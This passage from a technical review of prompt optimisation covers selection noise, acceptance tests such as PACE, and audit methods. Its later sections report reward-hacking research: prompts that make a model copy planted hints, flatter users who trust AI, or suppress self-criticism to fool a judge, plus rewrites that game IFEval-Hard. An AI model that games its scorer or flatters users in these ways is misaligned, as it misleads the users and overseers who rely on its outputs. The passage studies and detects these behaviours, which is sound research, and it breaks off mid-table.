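2. Subtract the gain that the prompt had on the original test set, so that every prompt is no better than the starting prompt on average.
3. Record the largest of the 36 remaining gains.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times and average the results.

The average gain from chance was 2.7 points, while the best prompt had gained 1.9. Chance produced a gain of at least 1.9 points in about three of every four samples. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points on the worst of ten genres, compared with 1.4 expected from chance. A gain that large would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time.

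Scoring prompts by their worst group worsens the problem, because taking the minimum is a second selection from noisy numbers. Across the three datasets studied, the gain expected from chance was about three times as large for the worst group as for balanced accuracy on the whole test set.

### Overfitting in earlier optimisers

By default, OPRO ranks instructions by their accuracy on the training examples, with no separate validation set. Yang and colleagues found that this accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. On the reasoning tasks in BBH, they used only 50 training examples. A typical OPRO search runs for 200 steps with eight instructions each, so it tests up to 1,600 instructions. With that many candidates, even moderate noise can make the winner's training accuracy much higher than its test accuracy.

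Yang and colleagues argued that the gap does little harm if every instruction overfits to a similar extent, because the ranking stays the same. In two experiments, they set aside a validation set as large as the training set, and the accuracy curves for the two sets rose and fell together. But each curve was an average over three searches, which hides how much chance affected any single instruction's score. The curves are good evidence that the search was making progress, but weak evidence that the instruction with the highest training score was the best one.

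Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, made a similar check of their own optimiser, LCP, which writes new prompts by contrasting good and bad ones. Training and validation accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.55, and training accuracy was no higher than validation accuracy. They concluded that LCP didn't overfit, and they left out the validation set. But with a correlation of about 0.5, the prompt that scores best in training can easily be the wrong choice. When they compared the prompt with the best training accuracy with the last one the search had written, the best-scoring prompt won only 53% of the time, so selecting on 50 examples was hardly better than taking the last prompt.

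A more efficient search doesn't remove this limit. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2025) introduces HbBoPs, which stops testing weak prompts early and uses a statistical model to predict which others are worth trying. It was tested on ten tasks with three task models, each time with a fixed pool of 250 prompts. On a scale where the best prompt in the pool has an error of 0 and the worst has an error of 1, the prompts HbBoPs selected averaged 0.029 on the selection set and 0.150 on the test set. Those selected by random search averaged 0.214 on the test set. HbBoPs' error on the selection set was already close to the lowest possible, so searching harder on the same examples could have achieved little more. Schneider and colleagues note that the prompt with the lowest error on the selection set may not have the lowest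 error on the test set.

### Randomness between repeated runs

A prompt's score can also change when the task model answers the same examples again. Many applications sample outputs at random, but some variation remains even when the model always picks the most likely next token. In Hu and Tang's main study, answers depended slightly on how the server grouped requests. Between runs with the same starting instruction, up to 1.5% of answers on the classification tasks changed between right and wrong. On GSM8K, which needs longer outputs, up to 9.8% changed, and the instruction's accuracy on the same 600 problems ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%.

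At the GSM8K rate, comparing a prompt with itself on 16 examples would have a standard error of about 8 points, so an optimiser could measure a sizeable gain for a prompt that hadn't changed. Hu and Tang's program avoided this within a search by running each prompt once on each example and storing the result, but a lucky answer then counted in the prompt's favour for the rest of the search.

Running each example several times reduces this kind of noise. Suppose the task model gets example $i$ right with probability $\pi_i$, and the optimiser runs each of $n$ examples $m$ times. The variance of the prompt's score is then

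$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_i)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi_i(1-\pi_i)]}{nm}$$

The first term comes from the choice of examples, and the second from randomness between runs. Repeating runs shrinks only the second, while adding examples shrinks both.

Suppose the model always gets half of the examples right and gets each of the others right half of the time. With one run on each of 16 examples, the standard error of the score is 10.8 points. Running each example four times reduces it to 7.7 points, while spending the same 64 runs on 64 different examples reduces it to 5.4. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when no more labelled examples are available.

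## Acceptance tests, evaluation budgets and reporting after a search

More examples reduce chance error, but each one requires another run of the task model. An optimiser can save runs by testing weak prompts on only a few examples. It can also require stronger evidence before it replaces the current best prompt. The user still needs an unbiased estimate of how much the final prompt improves performance.

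### Dropping weak prompts early

TRIPLE (Shi et al., 2024) treats prompt selection as *best-arm identification*, the problem of finding which of several slot machines, or arms, pays best using a fixed number of plays. Each prompt is an arm, and each play is one run of a prompt on one example.

One version of TRIPLE uses *successive halving*. As Schneider and colleagues describe it, a budget of $B$ runs and $N$ prompts gives each prompt

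$$b=\frac{B}{N\log_2 N}$$

examples to begin with. The program drops the lower-scoring half of the prompts, doubles the number of examples for the rest, and repeats this until one prompt is left. With 64 prompts and 6,144 runs, it tests 64 prompts on 16 examples each, then 32 prompts on 32 examples, and so on up to 2 prompts on 512. Dividing the runs equally would give every prompt only 96.

The best prompt is most at risk of being dropped in the early rounds. Suppose one of the 64 prompts has a true accuracy of 80% and the others 70%. If their errors are independent, the best prompt has about a 17% chance of being dropped after the first 16 examples.

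Successive halving assumes that the score is an average over examples, so that a small random sample gives a fair early estimate. This holds for exact match but not for accuracy on the worst of several groups, because a sample of 16 examples may include none from some groups.

It is also hard to know in advance whether to start with many prompts on few examples or few prompts on many. *Hyperband* tries several starting points. Schneider and colleagues use it in their method HbBoPs, starting with at least 10 examples per prompt. With a selection set of 160 examples, their settings give the following schedule:

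| Bracket | Prompts tested on 10 examples | On 20 | On 40 | On 80 | On 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 5 |

HbBoPs returns the best of the prompts it has tested on all 160 examples. Plain Hyperband picks the prompts for each bracket at random, whereas HbBoPs uses a model that predicts accuracy from embeddings of the instruction and the worked examples. It therefore also relies on similar prompts having similar scores.

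Dropping prompts early helps most when the budget is small. Schneider and colleagues allowed enough runs to test 25 of 250 prompts in full. After half of these runs, Hyperband with randomly picked prompts had an average selection-set error 47% lower than a search that predicted promising prompts but tested each one on every example. By the end, the difference was 11%. HbBoPs did about 24% better than TRIPLE's successive halving after a quarter of the runs, but by the end the median difference on test data was almost zero.

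### Rules for replacing the incumbent

Both methods choose from a fixed pool of prompts. An optimiser that keeps revising one prompt must instead decide in each round whether the best new revision should replace the current prompt. Hu and Tang compared several rules for this decision. Let $W$ be the number of examples that only the revision gets right, and $L$ the number that only the current prompt gets right.

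- *Accept any gain.* The revision replaces the incumbent if $W>L$.
- *McNemar test.* If the two prompts were equally good, each of the $W+L$ examples would be like a coin toss. The revision replaces the incumbent only if the chance of at least $W$ heads is below a limit, usually 5%. Five wins and no losses pass (3.1%), but six wins and one loss do not (6.3%).
- *Select, then confirm.* The optimiser picks the best revision on one half of the selection set. The revision replaces the incumbent only if it also scores higher on the other half.
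- *Bayesian threshold.* The optimiser combines the measured gain with what earlier runs showed about typical revisions, and accepts if the expected true gain is positive.

For a single revision, the Bayesian rule comes down to a minimum measured gain. If revisions change accuracy by $\mu$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$, and the comparison has a standard error of $e$, the measured gain must exceed

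$$\tau=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Suppose the average revision is 3 points worse than the incumbent, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the two prompts disagree on 10% of examples. The acceptance threshold is then 7.5 points with 16 examples and 0.5 points with 256. Accepting any gain is right only if revisions neither help nor harm on average ($\mu=0$).

Hu and Tang took the values of $\mu$ and $s$ from pilot runs in which they scored every revision on 600 held-out examples. Most users with that many labelled examples would do better to put them in the selection set. Hu and Tang also tried estimating the values during the search. In one early run, the estimate of $s$ fell to zero and the rule began to accept revisions that had scored worse than the incumbent. They then added a requirement that the measured gain be positive.

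### PACE and what it guarantees

A McNemar test needs a fixed number of examples. Checking the result after every example and stopping the first time the test passes would raise the error rate above 5%. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that allows such early stopping.

PACE runs the incumbent and the revision on the same examples and skips those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, called its wealth, and bets half its wealth on the revision at each remaining example. A win, where only the revision is right, multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. At a 5% level, PACE accepts the revision once the wealth reaches 20. Seven wins in a row bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so a revision needs at least eight wins, or ten if it loses once. PACE keeps the incumbent if the examples run out first.

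If the revision is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best, and the expected wealth never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20, however often the program checks it.

This guarantee covers one decision and, as ZayxShawn states, doesn't extend to a whole run. Over 100 revisions no better than the incumbent, PACE could still accept five on average. The guarantee also requires that the revision be chosen before the test and that the test examples play no part in choosing it. Hu and Tang point out that optimisers usually break both conditions. If an optimiser picks the best-looking of four useless revisions and tests it on the same examples, the limit on the error rate rises from 5% to 20%.

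PACE can also reject real improvements. When a revision wins a share $w$ of the examples on which the prompts differ, the wealth tends to grow only if

$$w\log 1.5+(1-w)\log 0.5>0$$

which requires $w$ to be above 63%. Suppose a revision is 2 points better and the prompts differ on 10% of examples. The revision wins 60% of those, so the wealth tends to shrink, and testing on more examples doesn't help. Betting a fifth of the wealth instead of half would let it grow, but reaching 20 would typically take about 1,500 examples.

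### Trials of the rules

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved mathematics and science problems, using 40 examples for selection and a separate 120 to check the results. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Accepting any gain led to about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these changes brought no improvement on the separate examples. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. With the 1.5B model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE raised it by 74 points and accepting any gain raised it by 54, but the second result varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than accepting any gain. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of examples did as well as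 PACE.

When the harmful instruction was milder, accepting any gain raised accuracy by 18 points and PACE by 14.

In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers at random. Accepting any measured gain led to 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no real improvement. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the smallest model and by 3.1 points with the middle one, though the second estimate is uncertain. It did not fall with the largest model. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy at about its starting level.

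Hu and Tang tested four rules over whole runs as part of their main study. With 16 selection examples, the totals over 32 runs per rule were:

| Rule | Revisions accepted | Accepted revisions that lowered held-out accuracy | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any gain | 69 | 19 | 7.2 points |
| Select, then confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 points |
| Bayesian threshold from pilot runs | 50 | 15 | 5.0 points |
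| McNemar test at 5% | 3 | 0 | 2.0 points |

No rule did better overall than accepting any gain. The Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points lower and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, but neither difference was significant. The comparison for the Bayesian threshold had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

The McNemar test rarely accepted a new prompt, since two prompts that differ on 10% of examples differ on only one or two out of 16. This lowered the score on the question-sorting task TREC by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. It didn't lower the score on Banking77, where accepting any gain didn't improve the prompt either.

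### Why the two sets of results can both hold

These trials did not include PACE, but the McNemar test is similarly strict, and the results don't contradict ZayxShawn's. PACE mainly prevented useless changes. In ZayxShawn's experiments, it could do this without missing much, because there was either one very large improvement to find or none. On TREC, Hu and Tang's loops found several moderate improvements, and a strict rule missed most of them. With the smaller model on TREC, the rule of accepting any gain let through 22 revisions, and only 4 of them lowered held-out accuracy.

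Hu and Tang also measured the effect of single decisions, separately from whole runs, by replaying decisions from earlier runs with a newly drawn selection set each time. With 16 examples, accepting any gain lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average. The Bayesian threshold raised it by 0.28 points, and PACE raised it by 0.02 because it almost never accepted anything. With 128 examples, all three rules raised accuracy: accepting any gain by 0.50 points, the Bayesian threshold by 0.66 and PACE by 0.43.

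So stricter rules helped with isolated decisions on small, fresh sets. Over a whole run on one reused set, a prompt that scored high by luck is hard to replace, which may give some of the same protection without a test. Hu and Tang's three runs with fresh selection sets are consistent with this explanation but too few to settle it. When the loop drew 64 new examples in every round, it accepted 33 revisions, compared with 16 when it reused one set, and 39% of the accepted revisions lowered accuracy, compared with 25%. The final gain was 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with a reused one.

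Random sampling of answers may also remove this protection if the program rescores the incumbent each round and a score that was high by chance drops. That could explain why accepting any gain led to 13 to 21 changes per run in ZayxShawn's second experiment but only about two in Hu and Tang's, where the program stored each answer.

The choice of rule therefore depends on how much the prompt can still improve. Accepting any gain is reasonable for a rough first prompt, as long as someone checks the result on held-out examples. A strict rule makes more sense for a prompt that already works well, especially if each change requires extra work, such as a new review before deployment.

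### Checking the gain on unused examples

None of these rules makes the selection score a fair report of progress. Hu and Tang tested several ways to estimate the gain after 19 rounds of a search, using 151 runs with 16 selection examples. The simplest correction was an *audit set* of examples that the search had never used, on which they scored only the starting prompt and the current one. The table shows the average error and the root-mean-square error, which also counts errors that cancel out in the average:

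| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Selection score, reduced by a formula | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit set of 16 examples | 32 | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit set of 64 examples | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Audit set of 128 examples | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

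An audit set of 64 examples increased the number of evaluations by only a tenth over what the search had used. The formula in the second row shrinks each recorded gain according to the estimated reliability of the scores. It needs no extra examples, but it removed too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other tasks.

Even an error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the true gain, which averaged 6.2 points in these runs. If the starting and final prompts disagree on 20% of examples, the standard error of the gain is 5.6 points with 64 examples, so a measured gain of 6 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 17 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 500 examples. Hu and Tang recommend reporting the held-out score and its standard error next to the selection score.

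An audit set is less useful when the selection set is already large. With 256 selection examples, the selection score had a root-mean-square error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for an audit of 64 examples.

### SIREN

An audit set measures one finished prompt. Somebody comparing models may also want to choose among several finished prompts for each one and still report a fair score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a method called SIREN for this purpose. It works as follows:

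1. The search ends and leaves a shortlist of prompts, which no longer changes.
2. SIREN takes a separate pool of examples and splits it at random into two halves.
3. It scores every prompt on one half and turns the scores into weights.
4. It scores the prompts again on the other half and takes the weighted average.
5. It repeats this for ten splits, averages the results and calculates a confidence interval.

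Each prompt's weight comes from one half of the examples and its score from the other, so a lucky score in step 3 doesn't carry over into step 4. If prompt $k$ has a score of $s_k$ in step 3, its weight is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is now a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour the best prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with 11 models and four search budgets. Random search had produced the shortlists in all 44 cases. The simplest alternative to SIREN was to score every prompt on the whole pool and report the highest score. That score was 3.06 points too high on average, and it correctly showed whether tuning had helped or harmed in 21 of the 44 cases. SIREN's average error was −0.01 points, and it was right in 42 cases.

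However, the reference values in this comparison follow SIREN's weighting rule. The experiments set $\tau=1$, which makes the weights almost equal when scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one prompt on a shortlist of ten is 40% accurate and the other nine are 30% accurate. The best prompt gets a weight of only 10.9%, so even with unlimited examples SIREN would report about 31.1%, while a user who deploys the best prompt would get 40%. Much of the 3.06 points may therefore be the real difference between the best prompt and a near-average of the shortlist.

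Zhang and colleagues address this by also comparing each method with a reference that follows its own rule. Over 176 cases in mathematics and law, the highest raw score then had an average absolute error of 0.22 points and SIREN had 0.24, and both got the direction right in 165 cases. But this second comparison treats the collected scores as if they were the whole population, so it can't show how much luck raised the winner's score.

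Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by simulating prompts that were all equally good, so every rule had the same correct answer. With 50 prompts and 500 examples, the highest raw score was 4.29 points too high on average. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN's interval.

A lower $\tau$ would bring SIREN's estimate closer to the accuracy of the best prompt. But giving all the weight to the top scorer makes the intervals less reliable when two prompts are nearly tied, because a few examples can change which one wins. In another simulation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time under that rule, compared with at least 93.7% with $\tau=0.1$. Someone who plans to deploy a single prompt can avoid the problem by choosing it first and then scoring it on examples that weren't used to choose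 it.

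## Prompts that exploit flaws in the score

Testing the chosen prompt on unused examples corrects for luck, but not for a scoring rule that overrates some kinds of output.

Suppose prompt A answers 70% of questions well and prompt B answers 65% well. B's answers sound more confident, and a judge passes 75% of them, compared with 70% of A's. If the judge passes only B's answer on 10% of the questions and only A's on 5%, B scores higher about 57% of the time on a set of 16 questions and about 98% of the time on a set of 256. Using more examples helps protect an optimiser from picking a prompt that was merely lucky, but here it makes the optimiser almost certain to pick the worse prompt.

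### Goodhart's law and the proxy gap

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the law to language models. At first, outputs with high scores tend to be good. Strong optimisation then leads to outputs of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's training data.

Write $g(p)$ for the proxy gap, the systematic error $S(p)-Q(p)$ in a prompt's score. With $p_0$ for the starting prompt, a gain in the score has two parts:

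$$S(p)-S(p_0)=\big[Q(p)-Q(p_0)\big]+\big[g(p)-g(p_0)\big]$$

The optimiser measures only the score, so a point gained by exploiting a flaw in the score counts as much as a point of true quality. In one of Wahi's production systems, a prompt that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

A longer search is more likely to find a prompt that exploits a rare flaw in the score. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers an error that adds 20 points to its score. A search that tries 10 candidates has a 1% chance of finding such a prompt. A search that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance, and if it finds one, it will probably select it. Checking the judge against human grades on 100 ordinary outputs would probably miss the error.

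Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that as optimisation raised a reward model's score, an independent measure of quality eventually fell. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) states that larger reward models delayed this fall but did not prevent it. It also reports that models trained against a scorer of reasoning steps reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy did not change. Part of the gain in score came from changes in style.

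A flawed score can also produce other curves. Wahi cites an analysis in which true quality could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the scorer's errors lie. Flaws can also be deliberate. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, tampered feedback made optimised prompts less safe.

### Training, sampling and prompting

In the second paper, Wahi compares prompt optimisation with two other ways of raising a score. Training changes the model's weights, while *best-of-n* sampling keeps them fixed, draws $n$ outputs for each input and returns the one with the highest score. If the scorer overrates long answers, training can make the model wordier, best-of-n can return the longest output, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate.

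Best-of-n sampling can return only outputs that the model already produces sometimes. If 0.5% of outputs contain an exploit that earns the top score, the best of 16 outputs contains it about 8% of the time, and the best of 256 about 72%. Changing the prompt can make the exploit common in one step, and the new instruction then applies to every later input. Training can also make the exploit common, but people can't read it in the weights as they can read a prompt.

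Many systems optimize the prompt and also select the highest-scoring of several outputs. Suppose a new prompt raises the frequency of an exploit from 0.5% to 5%, and outputs with the exploit score higher than those without it. The best of 16 outputs will then contain the exploit 56% of the time. Testing the prompt without the selection step would miss most of the damage, because only 5% of outputs would contain the exploit.

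### Why distance from the starting behaviour doesn't settle the matter

Developers who train models on a flawed score often penalise large changes in behaviour. They can measure the change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when the new output probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. With $\pi_0$ for the old probabilities and $\pi$ for the new ones,

$$d=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

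A small change does limit the harm. If the scorer's errors on single outputs all lie within a range of width $M$, the proxy gap can change by at most

$$M\sqrt{d/2}$$

If errors range from 0 to 1, the gap can grow by at most 0.1 when the divergence is 0.02. When the divergence is 2, the limit rises to 1, which rules nothing out.

But this is only a ceiling, and a method that moves further may stay well below it. Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs, all worthless. The scorer wrongly gives the second one a score of 1 and the others 0, so the whole average score is proxy gap:

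| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large change | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Small change | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The large change moves away from the overrated output, so the gap shrinks. The small change moves towards it.

Wahi then works through a model with five outputs, whose average true quality is 0.31 at the start. One scorer overrates two outputs that are poor and rare. Another overrates a worthless output that the model already gives half of the time. Flexible optimisation, which can shift probability freely among the outputs, stands for training. A restricted family of changes stands for prompting, though Wahi doesn't claim that real prompts behave this way. The table shows what happens to true quality:

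| Method | Scorer that overrates rare outputs | Scorer that overrates the commonest output |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible optimisation | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls from the start |
| Best-of-n | Rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Falls from the start |
| Restricted changes | 0.60 at the largest change allowed | 0.04 at the largest change allowed |

With the first scorer, the restriction helps, because the changes it allows can't make the rare outputs dominate. Best-of-n's true quality is highest with eight draws and falls to 0.18 with 256. With the second scorer, the exploit is so close to the starting behaviour that even restricted changes raise the worthless output's share from 50% to about 92%.

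If training can produce every behaviour that prompting can, and others, its worst case is at least as bad. Training isn't necessarily more dangerous in practice, since a search through more possibilities may never find the worst one. Limiting a prompt's length doesn't limit how far the model's behaviour diverges, because one line can change it more than a page of background.

### GEPA with deliberately flawed scores

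Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built three tasks with known flaws in the score:

- *Hinted MMLU* uses multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside one option, and the score rewards the hinted answer. On the other half, it rewards the correct answer.
- *Targeted Sycophancy* uses messages from invented users who ask about delusional ideas. Summaries of past conversations show whether each user trusts AI uncritically. The score rewards agreement with trusting users. With sceptical users, it rewards sensible replies, such as those that offer a more realistic explanation.
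- *Word Chain* asks for a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair occurs in the same set phrase. The model must also list reasons why its links might be invalid. The judge that scores the chain reads this self-criticism, so an honest answer can lose points.

Biddulph and Carroll had designed the flaws, so they could also calculate a *true reward*. It is always higher for the correct answer in Hinted MMLU and for the sensible reply in Targeted Sycophancy. In Word Chain, it is the average of two scores, one for the chain with all commentary removed and one for genuine self-criticism.

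Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the task model. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 revised the prompts, depending on the run. In three of the four versions of the search, they told the reviser to write whatever raised the score, including exploits, because the revisers seemed reluctant to suggest exploits. Two of those three versions also showed the reviser high-scoring answers from a copy of Qwen trained with reinforcement learning on the same flawed score.

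In the runs that asked for exploits without showing such answers, GEPA generally raised the flawed score, lowered the true reward and made exploitation more common. The highest-scoring prompts from the whole experiment show how far apart the two measures can get. All eight came from runs that asked for exploits. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, and the exploit rate counts only examples on which the exploit was possible:

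| Task | Flawed score | True reward | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (best prompt for each of six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The prompt for the black squares had a flawed score of 0.89 and a true reward of 0.39. It led the model to choose the marked option on every hinted question, which added 0.50 to the flawed score and nothing to the true reward. The remaining 0.39 came from the half of the questions without hints, about 78% of which the model got right. A user who tried the prompt only on questions without hints would not notice the problem.

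GEPA found the exploits less reliably without an instruction to look for them. In Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain, only one of the nine runs without that instruction on each task produced prompts with an exploit rate above 60%. The exploit in Hinted MMLU was easier to find, and the instruction raised the final score on that task by only 0.06. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens to true quality once a search finds a flaw, but ordinary searches probably find flaws less often than the searches in this experiment did.

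### How often the prompt states the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll also asked whether a reviewer could spot the exploit by reading the prompt. For each exploited example, a judge model read the prompt and decided whether it described the exploit. For comparison, they trained Qwen on the same scores with reinforcement learning, and the judge looked for the exploit in the reasoning Qwen wrote before each answer.

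Among prompts and models that exploited the score often, the prompts stated the exploit more consistently in all three tasks. The difference was largest in Word Chain:

| What the judge read | Share of exploited examples in which it found the exploit |
|---|---|
| GEPA prompts from runs that asked for exploits | 93% |
| GEPA prompts from the one ordinary run that exploited often | 32% |
| Reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning | 1% |

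The best Word Chain prompt told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt about its answer. The best Targeted Sycophancy prompt sorted users into believers and sceptics and forbade the model to question the believers' ideas. A model could learn the same behaviour in training without any written rule.

The choice of tasks favoured the prompts, because all three exploits are simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning about them. More complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, often appear in the model's reasoning, and Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to have the same advantage there.

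The verdicts on reasoning were also less certain than those on prompts. When Claude Opus 5 repeated a sample of the judgements, it disagreed with the original judge, GPT-5, on 4% of the prompts and 18% of the reasoning. In Targeted Sycophancy, the models that exploited most often had stated the exploit in their reasoning in 45% of cases, by GPT-5's count. Claude counted more of the reasoning as stating the exploit, and Biddulph and Carroll estimate that using its verdicts would raise the figure to about 75%, still below the figure for prompts. Two people who labelled 120 items each agreed with the judges 88% of the time and with each other 93% of the time.

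False alarms were rare in two of the tasks. Among prompts with an exploit rate of at most 20%, the judge flagged 4% in Targeted Sycophancy and 5% in Word Chain. It flagged 54% in Hinted MMLU, mostly because Qwen did not always follow a prompt's instruction to exploit the score. Some hints were made-up earlier answers, which the user's message told the model not to rely on. Removing that warning raised one optimised prompt's score from 0.69 to 0.87. The judge had correctly identified a bad instruction that a model better at following instructions might have followed.

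An exploit can be hard to spot in a long prompt full of useless instructions, so Biddulph and Carroll had a language model propose passages to remove and measured the score after each removal. They could often cut a prompt to less than half its length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the exploit remained just as easy to find. The black-square prompt shrank from 664 characters to 208, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.82.

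Some prompts encourage an exploit without describing it. One told the model to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", and the model then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. In an early version of Word Chain, some prompts required every link to be strong and every chain to have exactly three words. The model usually used a weak link and didn't mention the problem. A prompt also doesn't need to mention a bad habit that the task model already has.

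### Removing the exploit from the prompt

Because the prompts usually stated the exploit, Biddulph and Carroll tried deleting it. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the known exploit and asked it to remove every instruction that encouraged the exploit and leave the rest alone. This step, which they call *sanitisation*, lowered the flawed score, raised the true reward and made exploitation less common.

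In Word Chain, they also tried it without describing the exploit. The model received only a general definition of an exploit as any strategy that uses a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the task well:

| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA returned them | 0.39 | 47% |
| Sanitised with a description of the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| Sanitised with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% |

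The general definition failed here because the model didn't flag an instruction to leave out self-criticism as an exploit. It was given only the prompt, which didn't show that every user would ask for self-criticism. In the other two tasks, where an instruction to copy a hint or flatter a trusting user looks wrong by itself, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

Even with a description, a quarter of the Word Chain answers still lacked genuine self-criticism. Some of this may come from the task model's own tendency, which deleting text from the prompt can't remove. Sanitised prompts also sometimes kept traces of the exploit. One described the model as a "logic engine" that works with a grading script, and this wording alone made the model copy the script's answer more often.

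Deleting part of a prompt can change what the rest tells the model to do, so sanitised prompts need checking. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt told the model to agree with trusting users and to correct sceptical ones with sympathy. After the deletion, it told the model to correct everyone with sympathy. That suits this task, where every user holds a delusional belief, but such a prompt could make a general chatbot reject reasonable spiritual or existential questions. Biddulph and Carroll say that maximising their true reward for this task would be undesirable in practice.

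### Gamed prompts on IFEval-Hard

Prompts can also exploit flaws in a score that nobody planted. On IFEval-Hard, the optimiser rewrites each request until the model's response meets the request's requirements. Singhal and colleagues noticed that some rewrites passed by changing the task. One request required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. Other rewrites lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words the user had never mentioned.

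A limit tighter than the user's gives the model a margin for error. That margin was valuable because Singhal and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and looked for one that passed every time. A prompt that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs, compared with 90% for one that succeeds 99.5% of the time. Text written to the tighter limit meets the user's limit, but it may be a third shorter than the user wanted.

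GPT-4.1 decided which prompts were gamed, by a majority of three votes:

| Prompts | Judged to be gamed | Passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original IFEval-Hard requests | 12.8% | – |
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO with an instruction to change as little as possible | 31% | 75.7% |

The judge flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised requests, so some of its flags must be wrong. A rough correction assumes that all of those flags were errors, that the judge wrongly flags ungamed rewrites at the same rate, and that it misses no gamed ones. The corrected shares would be about 84% for TextGrad, 28% for PrefPO and 21% for the minimal-change version. The ranking stays the same, but TextGrad's rate goes from a little over twice PrefPO's to three times. Singhal and colleagues did not have people check the judge's verdicts, so the absolute figures remain uncertain.

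TextGrad gamed the score more than PrefPO but gained very little from it, since its 2-point lead is well within the margin of error. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO games less because it revises whichever prompt lost the comparison, so questionable edits don't build up along a single line of revisions. They did not test this explanation. Asking for minimal changes reduced gaming a little further, but the share of requests that passed all 20 runs fell by 7 points.

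### Tuning prompts to a lenient or a strict judge

IFEval-Hard's requirements are explicit, so a reader can compare a rewritten request with the original. In open-ended tasks, it is harder to tell whether a prompt has improved the answers or only raised the judge's scores. One test is to score the same prompt with a judge that was not used in the search.

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, did this with exam questions from Swiss law schools. They used two judges, the more lenient Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3, and tuned a prompt to each judge for four task models. Their version of ProTeGi drew its criticism from 60 questions and selected prompts on 240 others. They then scored every prompt with both judges on 2,541 new questions. The table gives the gain over the original prompt, in points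 out of 100:

| Task model | Tuned to lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
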